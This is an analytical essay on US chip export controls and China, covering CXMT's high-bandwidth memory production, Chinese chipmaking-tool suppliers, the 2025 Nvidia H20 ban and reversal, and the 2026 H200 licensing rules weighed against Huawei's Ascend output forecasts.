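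Downing reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers), has three factories, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, and plans to expand past 600,000 in total. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

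CXMT can't convert its other lines to HBM without extra machines to cut vertical holes through the memory dies, fill them with metal and bond the stack. Its yields are also low. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, meets specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation. CXMT decided to start limited production anyway because Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough memory elsewhere. If it reached SK Hynix's yield, it could make almost three times as much usable HBM from the same wafers.

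CXMT is the clearest case of a control giving a Chinese supplier customers. Samsung sold HBM to Chinese buyers until BIS stopped it. Those buyers will now take CXMT's memory, which costs more than foreign HBM and performs worse, and CXMT will learn from making it. But CXMT had begun work on HBM3E as early as 2024, so the control probably sped up an existing project.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) greatly reduced Huawei's output of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That estimate assumes Huawei had plenty of dies and is probably too high, but even half of it would be far more than Huawei made.

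Epoch AI expects the supply of Chinese HBM to remain the main limit on Huawei's computing power until about 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing power would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that ratio should fall to about 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. After that, the main limit should be the quality of Huawei's processors, because SMIC lacks EUV machines.

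Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain. In an optimistic case, with Chinese memory makers running 2 million wafers a month and devoting 30 percent of them to HBM, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than ten times Huawei's output in 2026.

### Customers for Chinese toolmakers

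The demand-side objection applies most strongly to companies that make chipmaking machines. American Affairs and Baums both argue that the controls brought Chinese toolmakers customers who had avoided them, and a toolmaker improves its machines mainly by seeing them fail in a working factory.

Gregory Allen tested this claim against company accounts and market data in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chinese toolmakers started very small. In 2023 they supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought, although the research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent. Allen also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly after 2015, when Beijing adopted its industrial plan Made in China 2025. The rate of growth slowed somewhat after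 2021, though it should have risen if the rules of October 2022 had set off a boom.

Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. One is that the rules of 2022 and 2023 stopped American firms and experts from helping Chinese toolmakers, who had relied on foreign parts and advice. The other is that Chinese factories, expecting tighter rules every year, rushed to buy foreign machines and had less money left for Chinese ones. Evidence from foreign toolmakers fits the second explanation. The three largest American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch firm, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were still absorbing their earlier purchases.

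If factories were stocking up on foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers would have gained orders later, as the stockpiles ran out. That seems to have happened. According to a CSIS essay on China's localization drive by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, Chinese firms' share of the domestic equipment market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, compared with 10 to 15 percent before the controls tightened. In etching and thin-film deposition, the share is now 40 percent. The figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but the rise is too large to be explained by differences in counting alone.

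The same essay cites a 2025 CSIS study, which found that Chinese chipmakers were designing American machines out of their factories by choosing other suppliers when planning production lines. Many American toolmakers were still selling more in China each year because the market was growing, but they told CSIS that sales would have grown much faster without this practice. Allen also reports that Chinese customers now ask foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

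Allen does not deny that the controls made Chinese firms keener to buy Chinese machines, but he argues that Beijing wanted this long before. In 2015 it planned to make half of all equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre production in China before 2020, and its own EUV machines before 2030. He also points to industries without American controls. China came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment, and Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, which helped its suppliers to serve Tesla's Chinese rivals.

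These examples show that selling to China doesn't keep Chinese competitors small. They are less useful for deciding whether controls help those competitors grow faster, since China might have done even better in solar equipment with a protected market. His most striking argument also leaves that question open. He imagines the United States offering China its nuclear submarines, and says Beijing would copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards. But the state is the only buyer of submarines, whereas Chinese toolmakers had to win over reluctant factory managers.

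Allen's data are consistent with the view that China has a toolmaking industry because of state policy, and that the controls probably explain part of its recent gain in customers. The size of the controls' effect is hard to estimate because Beijing was pressing factories to buy Chinese machines at the same time. Allen's figures also leave out Huawei's own toolmakers, which publish no accounts. SemiAnalysis reports that one of them, SiCarrier, recently raised $2.8 billion.

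The controls have also hurt American industry. American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of chipmaking equipment shipped there from the United States in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024. Allen's sources attribute much of the change to companies moving production abroad, where the early rules did not apply. He concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. This matches the sabotage model's result, although he bases his conclusion on accounts rather than theory.

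### Whether Chinese machines have loosened the limit

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think Chinese toolmakers' gains so far have probably come mostly from factories making mature chips. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. These orders give Naura revenue and practice but don't increase Huawei's supply of AI chips.

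Lithography remains the largest gap. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with parts from older ASML models, but a working prototype is far from a machine that prints thousands of good wafers a month. Analysts cited by UDN expect China to need at least ten years to match the existing technology. A Chinese expert also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck in Global Times, a state newspaper with reason to stress progress.

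Chinese machines are more likely to help with memory. Chinese firms already have 40 percent of the home market in etching and deposition, the steps that create the vertical connections in HBM. If their tools were good enough for CXMT, it could convert more ordinary memory lines to HBM whatever the US did. China can also still buy from abroad. Epoch AI notes that Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell China machines for etching these connections, which Lam Research cannot sell there.

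The controls have also steered Huawei towards techniques that need few restricted machines. LogicFolding, its method of stacking circuits in two layers, relies on bonding equipment that BIS mostly does not control. Besi, a Dutch company, leads in one type of bonding machine, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Naura showed its own bonding machine in March 2026. But Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and large, hot AI dies are much harder to stack than phone processors.

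The case for selling China advanced machines to deprive Naura of customers is therefore weak. SMIC would get better machines at once and would use them to make more and better chips for Huawei within a year or two, while the damage to Naura would be slow and might never happen if Beijing kept the company in business. The choice is harder for older machines. The United States still lets its toolmakers sell many of them to China, which takes orders from Naura in the production where it is learning. But some of these machines also work on 7-nanometre lines, so each sale may also help SMIC make more dies for Huawei.

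## The H20 chip: banned, then sold, in 2025

In 2025 the US government kept its limits on chipmaking machines and memory, but it stopped sales of a finished chip, Nvidia's H20, to China in April and allowed them again in July. Officials defended the July decision with the demand-side argument.

### A chip weakened on one measure only

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, and sold it in China throughout 2024. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, explained the design in August 2025 on *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. The rules limited how fast a chip could calculate, so Nvidia made the H20 about seven times slower than its H100. But they did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave it six stacks of HBM, one more than the H100. The H20's memory can deliver 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend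 910C.

The H20's fast memory suited it to inference. By 2025 the chip was more useful than when Nvidia designed it, because many AI developers were building reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and so depend heavily on memory speed. ITIF called the H20 comparable to the H100, which is fair for memory but not for computing speed.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. It used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a requirement on a company without publishing a rule. The stated reason, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is a supply-side reason. The government restricted AMD's MI308 chip at the same time, as Nellis and Freifeld reported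 in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

Three months later Nvidia announced that it would get licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio, though Heim noted that China denied the chip had been part of the trade talks. BIS kept the licence requirement and granted licences under it, so Washington could stop the sales again at any time.

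In August President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its revenue from the licensed sales and settled for 15 percent. He called the H20 obsolete and said that Huawei had a similar chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The 15 percent payment doesn't follow from either justification. If the H20 adds dangerously to China's computing power, money for the US Treasury does not reduce the danger. Heim said he could accept the sales in return for security concessions, but not for 15 percent. If the aim is to win customers from Huawei, a charge on American chips makes that harder, because Nvidia must either raise its price or earn less from each sale.

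Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (27 August 2025) that some Chinese customers had licences but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. The US government had not published a regulation requiring the 15 percent either. Kress thought Nvidia might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter. According to TrendForce, H20 sales that quarter came to about $50 million. Kress blamed the low sales on geopolitics and stronger competition in China, where Beijing was discouraging purchases. After the ban was reversed, too few H20s reached China to test whether selling them would hurt Huawei.

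### What the supporters of selling claimed

Jensen Huang made the fullest case on 28 May, while the ban was in force. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) he said that "China's AI moves on with or without US chips", and that the open question was whether it would run on American platforms. Half of the world's AI researchers were in China, he said, so the platform that won them would be positioned to lead worldwide. He also said Washington had assumed that China could not make AI chips, and that this was clearly wrong.

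David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the reversal on 15 July. He did not want to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could win much of it with a weaker chip. *NVIDIA's H20 AI Chip Ban Was Reportedly Lifted* (Zuhair) quotes him as saying that the sales would deprive Huawei of market share it could use to grow and compete with the United States globally. Lutnick said on television the same day that he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

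Sacks was mainly concerned with Huawei's sales, and Lutnick with the habits of Chinese developers. Huang spoke of both, and his company stood to gain. Together their case rests on three claims:

- Chinese firms will buy AI chips from someone, whatever Washington does.
- The chips they buy shape the software they write, which makes it costly to change supplier later.
- While they depend on Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and improves more slowly.

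### How many chips Huawei could offer instead

Chinese firms wanted chips, but under a ban they can buy only as many as Chinese makers produce. *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (TBPN Digest, 2025) summarises an interview in which Heim compared the about 200,000 Ascend chips Huawei was expected to make in 2025 with the 700,000 to 1,000,000 H20s Nvidia hoped to sell in China. He thought officials were paying too much attention to the chips' quality and too little to their number, and on ChinaTalk he asked them above all to reduce the quantity.

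The market was similar in 2024. Epoch AI cites reports that 200,000 Ascend 910Bs were made that year, compared with roughly a million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* adds that Alibaba and Baidu bought large numbers of H20s even though both design their own AI chips.

Heim's figures for each chip show what the H20 would have added. TBPN Digest gives the 910C about 80 percent of the H100's performance. If all 200,000 Ascends were 910Cs, the totals would be:

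| | Number in 2025 | Combined speed, in H100s | Combined memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 200,000 | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 700,000 to 1,000,000 | 100,000 to 143,000 | 2.8 million to 4 million |

Huawei's 200,000 chips would have matched the H20s in rated speed, but the H20s would have provided four to six times as much memory bandwidth. The ban on the H20 therefore did little to stop China from training models, but it took away most of the hardware suited to running them.

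The result depends heavily on the US government's figure of 200,000. Later evidence points to about 800,000, many made from stockpiled foreign parts. That many 910Cs would have had nearly the memory bandwidth of 700,000 H20s. If Chinese demand had stayed at the 1.5 million chips that TechInsights estimated for 2024, 800,000 Ascends and a million H20s would have exceeded it by 300,000, and some of Huawei's chips would have gone unsold. But demand was growing quickly, and Chinese developers were still complaining of a shortage, so the H20s would probably have displaced few Ascends or none. Even so, Sacks had a better case than Heim's comparison suggests, at least until Huawei's stockpile ran out.

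### What a developer gives up by leaving Nvidia

The claim about software is the most technical part of the case for selling. Most AI developers write in Python and use PyTorch, a free framework that Meta originally created. When a program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch passes the work to CUDA, whose libraries contain routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for the company's chips. CUDA runs only on Nvidia hardware. A developer can therefore depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code.

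McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes how Nvidia built this position. When Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, programmers had no reason to write for chips nobody owned, and buyers had no reason to want chips without programs. Nvidia made CUDA work on the gaming cards that millions of people already had, gave it away, and sent its own staff to help scientists rewrite their algorithms. In 2012, researchers used CUDA to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current wave of AI.

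CANN, which Huawei has been developing since at least 2019, does the same job for Ascend chips. Huawei also offers MindSpore, its own counterpart to PyTorch, and an adapter called torch_npu that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascends. When the adapter works, developers have to change little of their code.

Anyone who has written routines directly for CUDA must rewrite them for Huawei's Ascend chips, and some of Nvidia's libraries have only immature replacements or none. PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against torch_npu, which sits outside PyTorch's main code, so a new version of PyTorch can break it. Faults also take longer to diagnose because few other people use the system. McMahon quotes an intern at a Chinese company who had to train models on the Ascend 910B because better chips were scarce. He could rarely find solutions online, and Huawei's engineers had to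 solve some of the problems for him. Huawei has sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their training code, much as Nvidia once did with scientists.

These accounts come mostly from online posts and press interviews in 2024 and early 2025, so they show what kinds of problems developers face but not how serious those problems are. AMD's position suggests that they are serious. Heim notes that AMD's chips match Nvidia's on paper, yet it has less than 5 percent of the market. AMD can at least order as many chips from TSMC as it can sell. Huawei had weaker software and a more limited supply than AMD, so in an open market it would probably have struggled to win customers who could get Nvidia chips.

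Switching chips is easier for a finished model than for one still in training. A developer can train a model on Nvidia chips, save it in a common format called ONNX, and run it on Ascends. McMahon compares the format to a PDF, which opens on any computer. Some of a model's operations don't convert cleanly, however. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, and by 2025 a smaller version was reportedly running on Ascends.

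So the software tie is weakest for running finished models, which is what the H20 does best. Sacks saw this as a reason to sell the chip. McMahon suggests that running finished models may be Huawei's most immediate opportunity, and that this workaround could become standard if Washington banned the H20. But the H20 was a poor choice for Lutnick's purpose, since customers who only run models on Nvidia chips can switch more easily than those who train on them.

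### Whether dependence lasts

Just Security, in its reply to Lutnick, compares an AI chip to a generator. The owner of a generator can run it without the manufacturer and later replace it with another make, whereas a customer who buys electricity from a utility depends on the utility every day. Google once relied on Nvidia chips and now trains its Gemini models on processors it designed itself. Anthropic has moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. Just Security expects Chinese firms to manage the switch too, since they also have a political reason to leave Nvidia. Heim similarly treats the move from CUDA as a one-time effort.

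The American examples show that a company can leave Nvidia, but Google and Anthropic had good alternatives. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, judges that rewriting code and losing tuned libraries is still too great a burden for most developers, and says that even Amazon, Google and Meta largely rely on PyTorch and CUDA to get others to use their chips. A Chinese firm in 2025 faced the same burden, and the chip it could switch to was worse and hard to get. Its dependence on Nvidia therefore came partly from the quality and supply of the alternatives, and would weaken as Huawei improved, even if the firm's programmers were still used to Nvidia's software.

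The expectation of another ban weakens customers' dependence on Nvidia before any ban takes effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving to Huawei in a hurry after a ban would cost a company 10, while preparing in advance would cost 4. Preparing is worthwhile if the company puts the chance of a ban above 40 percent. If the company depended more on Nvidia, so that a hurried move cost 20 but preparing still cost 4, a chance above 20 percent would be enough. Greater dependence can therefore give a customer more reason to prepare to leave.

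Heim said that in August 2025 the large Chinese cloud companies wanted H20s but were all already buying some Ascends as a precaution. Chinese leaders reportedly found Lutnick's talk of addiction insulting and pressed firms harder to stop buying H20s, according to OODA Loop.

A modest number of chips may be enough for those preparations. Heim suggested that 200,000 Ascends could be enough to establish a base of developers. How fast CANN improves depends more on how many teams work with the chips than on the country's total computing power. If each team had 1,000 chips, 200,000 would supply 200 teams.

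Huawei would have sold its 200,000 Ascend chips with or without a ban on the H20, so reopening H20 sales could not have stopped Chinese developers from learning to use them. Supporters of selling can still argue that a ban sends China's best programmers to those chips. At most, reopening sales could have left more of that work to weaker teams, or to teams that treated Ascend as a backup.

Huawei's software has improved since then. Wccftech reports that a 2026 version, CANN Next, lets developers write code in a style close to CUDA's and tunes it for Ascend chips, and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the Ascend 950PR. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that developers are beginning to optimise Chinese models for Chinese chips and attributes Nvidia's smaller role to necessity. This fits Huang's warning that a ban would strengthen rival platforms, but the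 shift came after Beijing had also begun to restrict purchases, so it is unclear how much of the necessity Washington created.

### Whether scarcity speeds Huawei up

In August 2025, Brookings argued for selling the H20 to China. It said that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more China will invest in its own, because the shortage gives Huawei a larger market at home and abroad. It added that Huawei has sold enormous numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Because future AI services will split their work between such devices and data centres, companies in those regions may also prefer Huawei chips for their data centres if the chips are nearly as good as American ones.

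China began investing in its chip industry long before the shortage. According to figures cited by ITIF, the state put 139 billion yuan into its main chip fund in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2014 round came before any of the controls discussed here. Each later round was larger, as Brookings would predict, but a government already committed to building a chip industry might have increased its funding anyway.

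Heim doubted that lost AI orders would slow the factories much. Phone processors are the first chips made on each new process node, he said, and SMIC would keep developing its technology for Huawei's phones even if nobody bought an Ascend. He also said that Volkswagen made a lot of money in China without preventing the rise of BYD, the Chinese carmaker.

Selling H20s to China might also have brought forward the competition from Huawei abroad that Sacks and Brookings wanted to prevent. While Huawei cannot make enough chips, each Ascend it sells to Alibaba is one it cannot sell in Brazil. If Nvidia supplied more of the Chinese market, Huawei would have more chips to export, unless the lost Chinese orders slowed its growth.

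In a July 2025 letter, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China opposed the H20 sales because the chip was far better than anything Huawei could make (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). In a second committee letter, in August, he proposed a compromise in which the United States would sell only chips slightly better than the best China could produce in commercial quantities, and would hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. He also rejected Lutnick's habit of ranking chips only against Nvidia's other chips, rightly, since Nvidia's fourth-best chip improves every year even if Huawei's chips do not.

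The proposal could have kept some Chinese developers using CUDA while limiting the computing power they received. But it would have done little to take sales from Huawei, because imports displace Huawei's chips only when there are enough to meet most of the demand. Stricter enforcement of the cap would have made the sales less useful for Sacks's goal.

### Lost revenue and American research

ITIF also argued that American chip firms need foreign sales to pay for the next generation of products, and cited the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia announced after the April ban. Export controls could weaken American research in this way even if they did not help Huawei.

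The charge was an accounting loss on chips Nvidia could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy. Reusing some of the materials reduced the charge to $4.5 billion. The lost sales were larger. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales in the next. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, although Kress had said in May that the chip had no market outside China.

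Nvidia's spending on research and development rose to $3.99 billion in the quarter of the ban, from $2.72 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2025). In the same quarter it spent $14.1 billion buying back its own shares, about three times the charge. In August it raised its forecast for growth in operating expenses, most of which are research, while assuming no H20 sales to China. The Daily Upside reports that Nvidia's revenue rose 85 percent to $81 billion in a 2026 quarter, with none from H200 sales in China.

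A better version of the argument is that a larger market makes more chip designs worth attempting, because designing a chip costs about the same however many Nvidia sells. This applies even if Nvidia is not short of cash. Kress expected the Chinese market for AI chips to reach nearly $50 billion, more than Nvidia's revenue in the quarter of the ban. Losing it might eventually lead Nvidia to drop a project, especially if demand elsewhere fell. There was no sign of this in 2025. On the call where it discussed the write-off, Nvidia confirmed that it would still release new products every year through 2028.

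ITIF supports limits on chipmaking machines, but the same reasoning would count more strongly against them. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said that China had provided 30 to 40 percent of toolmakers' revenue in some recent years. By comparison, the H20 brought in about 12 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter when Washington banned it. ITIF acknowledges that the machine limits are costly and proposes that toolmakers find new customers in friendly countries, as Nvidia was already doing.

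ITIF's complaint about how Washington imposed the ban is stronger. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the rules, and the government then changed them without giving Nvidia time to sell its inventory. Companies that expect such treatment have less reason to design chips to fit a published limit, and Washington needs them to do that if it wants them to sell China weaker chips.

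## The H200 chip: approved in December 2025, halted in November 2026

Nvidia shipped hardly any H20s after Washington let it resume sales. Five months after that decision, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. According to McGuire, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the limit US rules then set. Chinese firms could use it to train large models as well as to run them.

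### The reason officials gave

Officials again expected the sales to hurt Huawei. Two days after the announcement, *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, reported their reasoning, citing people familiar with it. They expected Chinese firms with powerful Nvidia chips to build on CUDA and put less work into Chinese alternatives. The government would keep issuing licences so that approved buyers stayed about 18 months behind the best American chips and remained "hooked" on American technology. Beijing had hinted that it might limit H200 imports, which the officials took as a sign that Chinese leaders expected the same effect.

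Executives at leading American AI labs told Albergotti that firms such as Alibaba would put H200s in data centres around the world and undercut American prices. The officials thought this unlikely, partly because too few H200s would go to China to matter.

That answer undermines their first claim, because sales too small to help Alibaba abroad are also too small to take many orders from Huawei. Both claims can be true only if software matters more than orders, so that keeping China's best programmers on CUDA hurts Huawei even while Huawei sells every Ascend chip it makes.

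Gregory Allen of CSIS told Albergotti that Nvidia would sell a lot of chips to China because export controls had made Huawei's "lousy". He was right about Huawei's difficulties but wrong about Nvidia's sales, because he did not account for Beijing keeping the chips out.

### The rules of January 2026

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now review H200 applications case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions.

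The new policy covers only exports from the United States. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that BIS still presumes denial if a company ships the same chips from another country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each chip to the United States before sending it to China. While the chip is in the United States, a laboratory tests it and the government collects a 25 percent import duty that Trump proclaimed on 14 January.

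The other conditions come from the rule and from summaries by Financial Express (2026), the legal news site JD Supra and the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*:

| Condition | Which argument it serves |
|---|---|
| The chip's TPP is below 21,000 (the H200's is about 16,000), and it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out | Supply-side, because it limits the power of each chip |
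| Shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of what US customers have received for use at home | Supply-side, because it limits the number of chips |
| An independent US laboratory tests the chips before export | Supply-side, because it checks that they are within the limit |
| The buyer screens its own customers and guards against remote use by others | Supply-side, because it aims to keep the computing power from barred users |
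| The exports delay no American order and take no factory capacity from American users | Neither. It protects American buyers |
| The exporter pays the 25 percent duty | Neither. It raises money, and makes the chips dearer or less profitable |

Only the permission to sell serves the demand-side argument. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a demand-side reason, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

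The first condition also conflicts with the plan that officials had described to Semafor. The plan was to keep buyers 18 months behind the best American chips, which requires a limit that rises as those chips improve, but BIS fixed the limit at chips already on sale in January 2026. By November the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest products. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that month that China might get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years.

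The volume limit was more generous than it sounds. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimated that it would allow at most a million chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s. Roughly half were H200s, and about three-quarters of those were in the United States. Half of that American stock is about 790,000 chips, which the think tank raised to a million to allow for errors in the sales data and for AMD's similar chip. The limit would barely rise after that, because American buyers had moved on to newer chips.

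BIS then approved nearly that many within six months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the government had licensed almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

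According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia the proposed conditions for H200 licences early in 2026, Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter relayed the two companies' suggested changes to US officials. It is not clear whether the department accepted any of the changes. The department says that it often discusses terms with licence applicants and that the final conditions protected national security. But Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US blacklist. If those chips came through a licensed sale, the checks on buyers failed.

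### McGuire's forecast

McGuire wrote his analysis in response to the December decision. He compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published in 2025 and combined them with assumptions about how many chips each would make. He calculated that Nvidia's lead in the power of its best chip would grow from fivefold to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. Nvidia planned a faster chip every year, while Huawei did not plan to release a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027.

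To turn this into totals, he made two sets of assumptions about Huawei, and deliberately cautious ones about Nvidia:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

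In the median case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls from just under 3 percent to 1 percent because its additional chips are weak and Nvidia's improve quickly. McGuire adds that even if Huawei raised its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

His estimate that 3 million H200s in 2026 would put China two to three years ahead uses Huawei's high case, to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales. He assumed another 4.5 million would follow in 2027. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the first 3 million equally, each would have 750,000 chips, with nearly three times the computing power of the largest data centre then in operation, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

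McGuire shared the AI executives' worry about data centres abroad. He found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China, and he attributed this to the chip shortage. H200s would remove that shortage, either directly or by freeing Chinese chips for export.

### How much China would have to want

McGuire adds the H200s to Huawei's entire chip output, which assumes that Huawei loses no sales. By the displacement formula, importing 3 million H200s takes no sales from Huawei only if Chinese buyers want at least 3 million more chips than Huawei can produce.

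One can add up different chips by converting them to H200s according to their rated speed. A 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H200 and a 950 as about half. McGuire's median case for 2026, half a million of each, therefore equals 650,000 H200s, and his high case equals 1.3 million. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's actual output at about 880,000. Chinese demand would have to be at least 3.65 million H200s in the median case, 4.3 million in the high case, and about 3.9 million using Epoch AI's figure.

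If demand was lower, Huawei would have lost sales. This table uses Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's output and assumes that buyers prefer the H200. All the quantities are in millions of H200s:

| Chinese demand in 2026 | Sales Huawei loses | Computing power China gains | Extra compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.88 (all of them) | 3.0 | 2.12 |
| 3.5 | 0.38 | 3.5 | 2.62 |
| 3.9 or more | 0 | 3.88 | 3.0 |

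Demand was probably below 3.9 million. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese firms had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026. Even if they wanted all of these on top of the Ascends they were buying, the total would be about 2.9 million. The H200's price also suggests lower demand. At the reported price in China of about $27,000 each, 3 million would have cost $81 billion, while Nvidia's finance chief had expected the whole Chinese market for AI chips to reach nearly $50 billion. That sum would buy about 1.9 million H200s, close to the number ordered.

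McGuire's figures suggest that Chinese demand could exceed 3.9 million H200s. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, and 3.9 million H200s is only about 17 percent of the computing power Nvidia made in 2026. But Chinese cloud companies now spend about a seventh of what American ones do on AI data centres. McGuire says this is mainly because they can't get chips. If so, their spending would have risen once H200s were on sale, but nobody knows by how much because Chinese buyers never got the chance to buy them.

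His claim that selling 3 million H200s to China would not hurt Huawei is therefore uncertain, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even in the first row of the table, where Huawei sells nothing all year, China gets 3 million H200s' worth of computing power, compared with 2 million in Huawei's high case for 2027. For the sale to leave China worse off, one year without orders would have to reduce Huawei's later output by the equivalent of more than 2.1 million H200s, about two and a half times what it made in 2026.

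The rule allowed much smaller sales. If Chinese firms wanted 2 million H200s and could buy at most a million, they would still have lacked a million, more than Huawei's whole output in 2026, so Huawei would have sold every chip it made. The rule's supply-side limit therefore prevented the effect that officials had given as the reason for the sales. However, buyers in a shortage often order more than they need. If half of the H200 orders were padding, a million chips would have met the real demand, and Huawei could have lost customers who had bought Ascends only as a stopgap.

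### How the forecast held up

Product plans are a weak basis for a forecast, because companies revise them and announce them partly to impress customers and governments. Huawei has since brought its schedule forward, and Nvidia may not deliver everything on time. In McGuire's H200 scenario, 3 million H200s are 9 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and 4.5 million are 3 percent in 2027. For both figures to hold, Nvidia's output must grow from the equivalent of about 33 million H200s to about 150 million in one year. A delay to one generation of chips would leave Huawei's share well above the 2 percent he predicted for 2027.

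The forecast for 2026 has been more accurate than the figures behind it. Huawei was on course to make about 1.5 million chips, halfway between his two cases. Its computing power is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, as in his high case. But Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at the equivalent of about 23 million H100s, which are as fast as H200s, while his figures imply 33 million. He overestimated Nvidia's output and, in his high case, Huawei's by a similar proportion, so the ratio in that case was right.

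He was less accurate about 2025. He said 800,000 Ascends would be double the highest public estimates, but that now looks like the most likely figure. He also suggested that TSMC might have made nearly all of Huawei's recent AI dies, and SMIC few or none. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about a million Ascend 950s, which came out after TSMC cut off the companies buying for Huawei. Unless Huawei found another foreign source, SMIC can make AI dies in large numbers.

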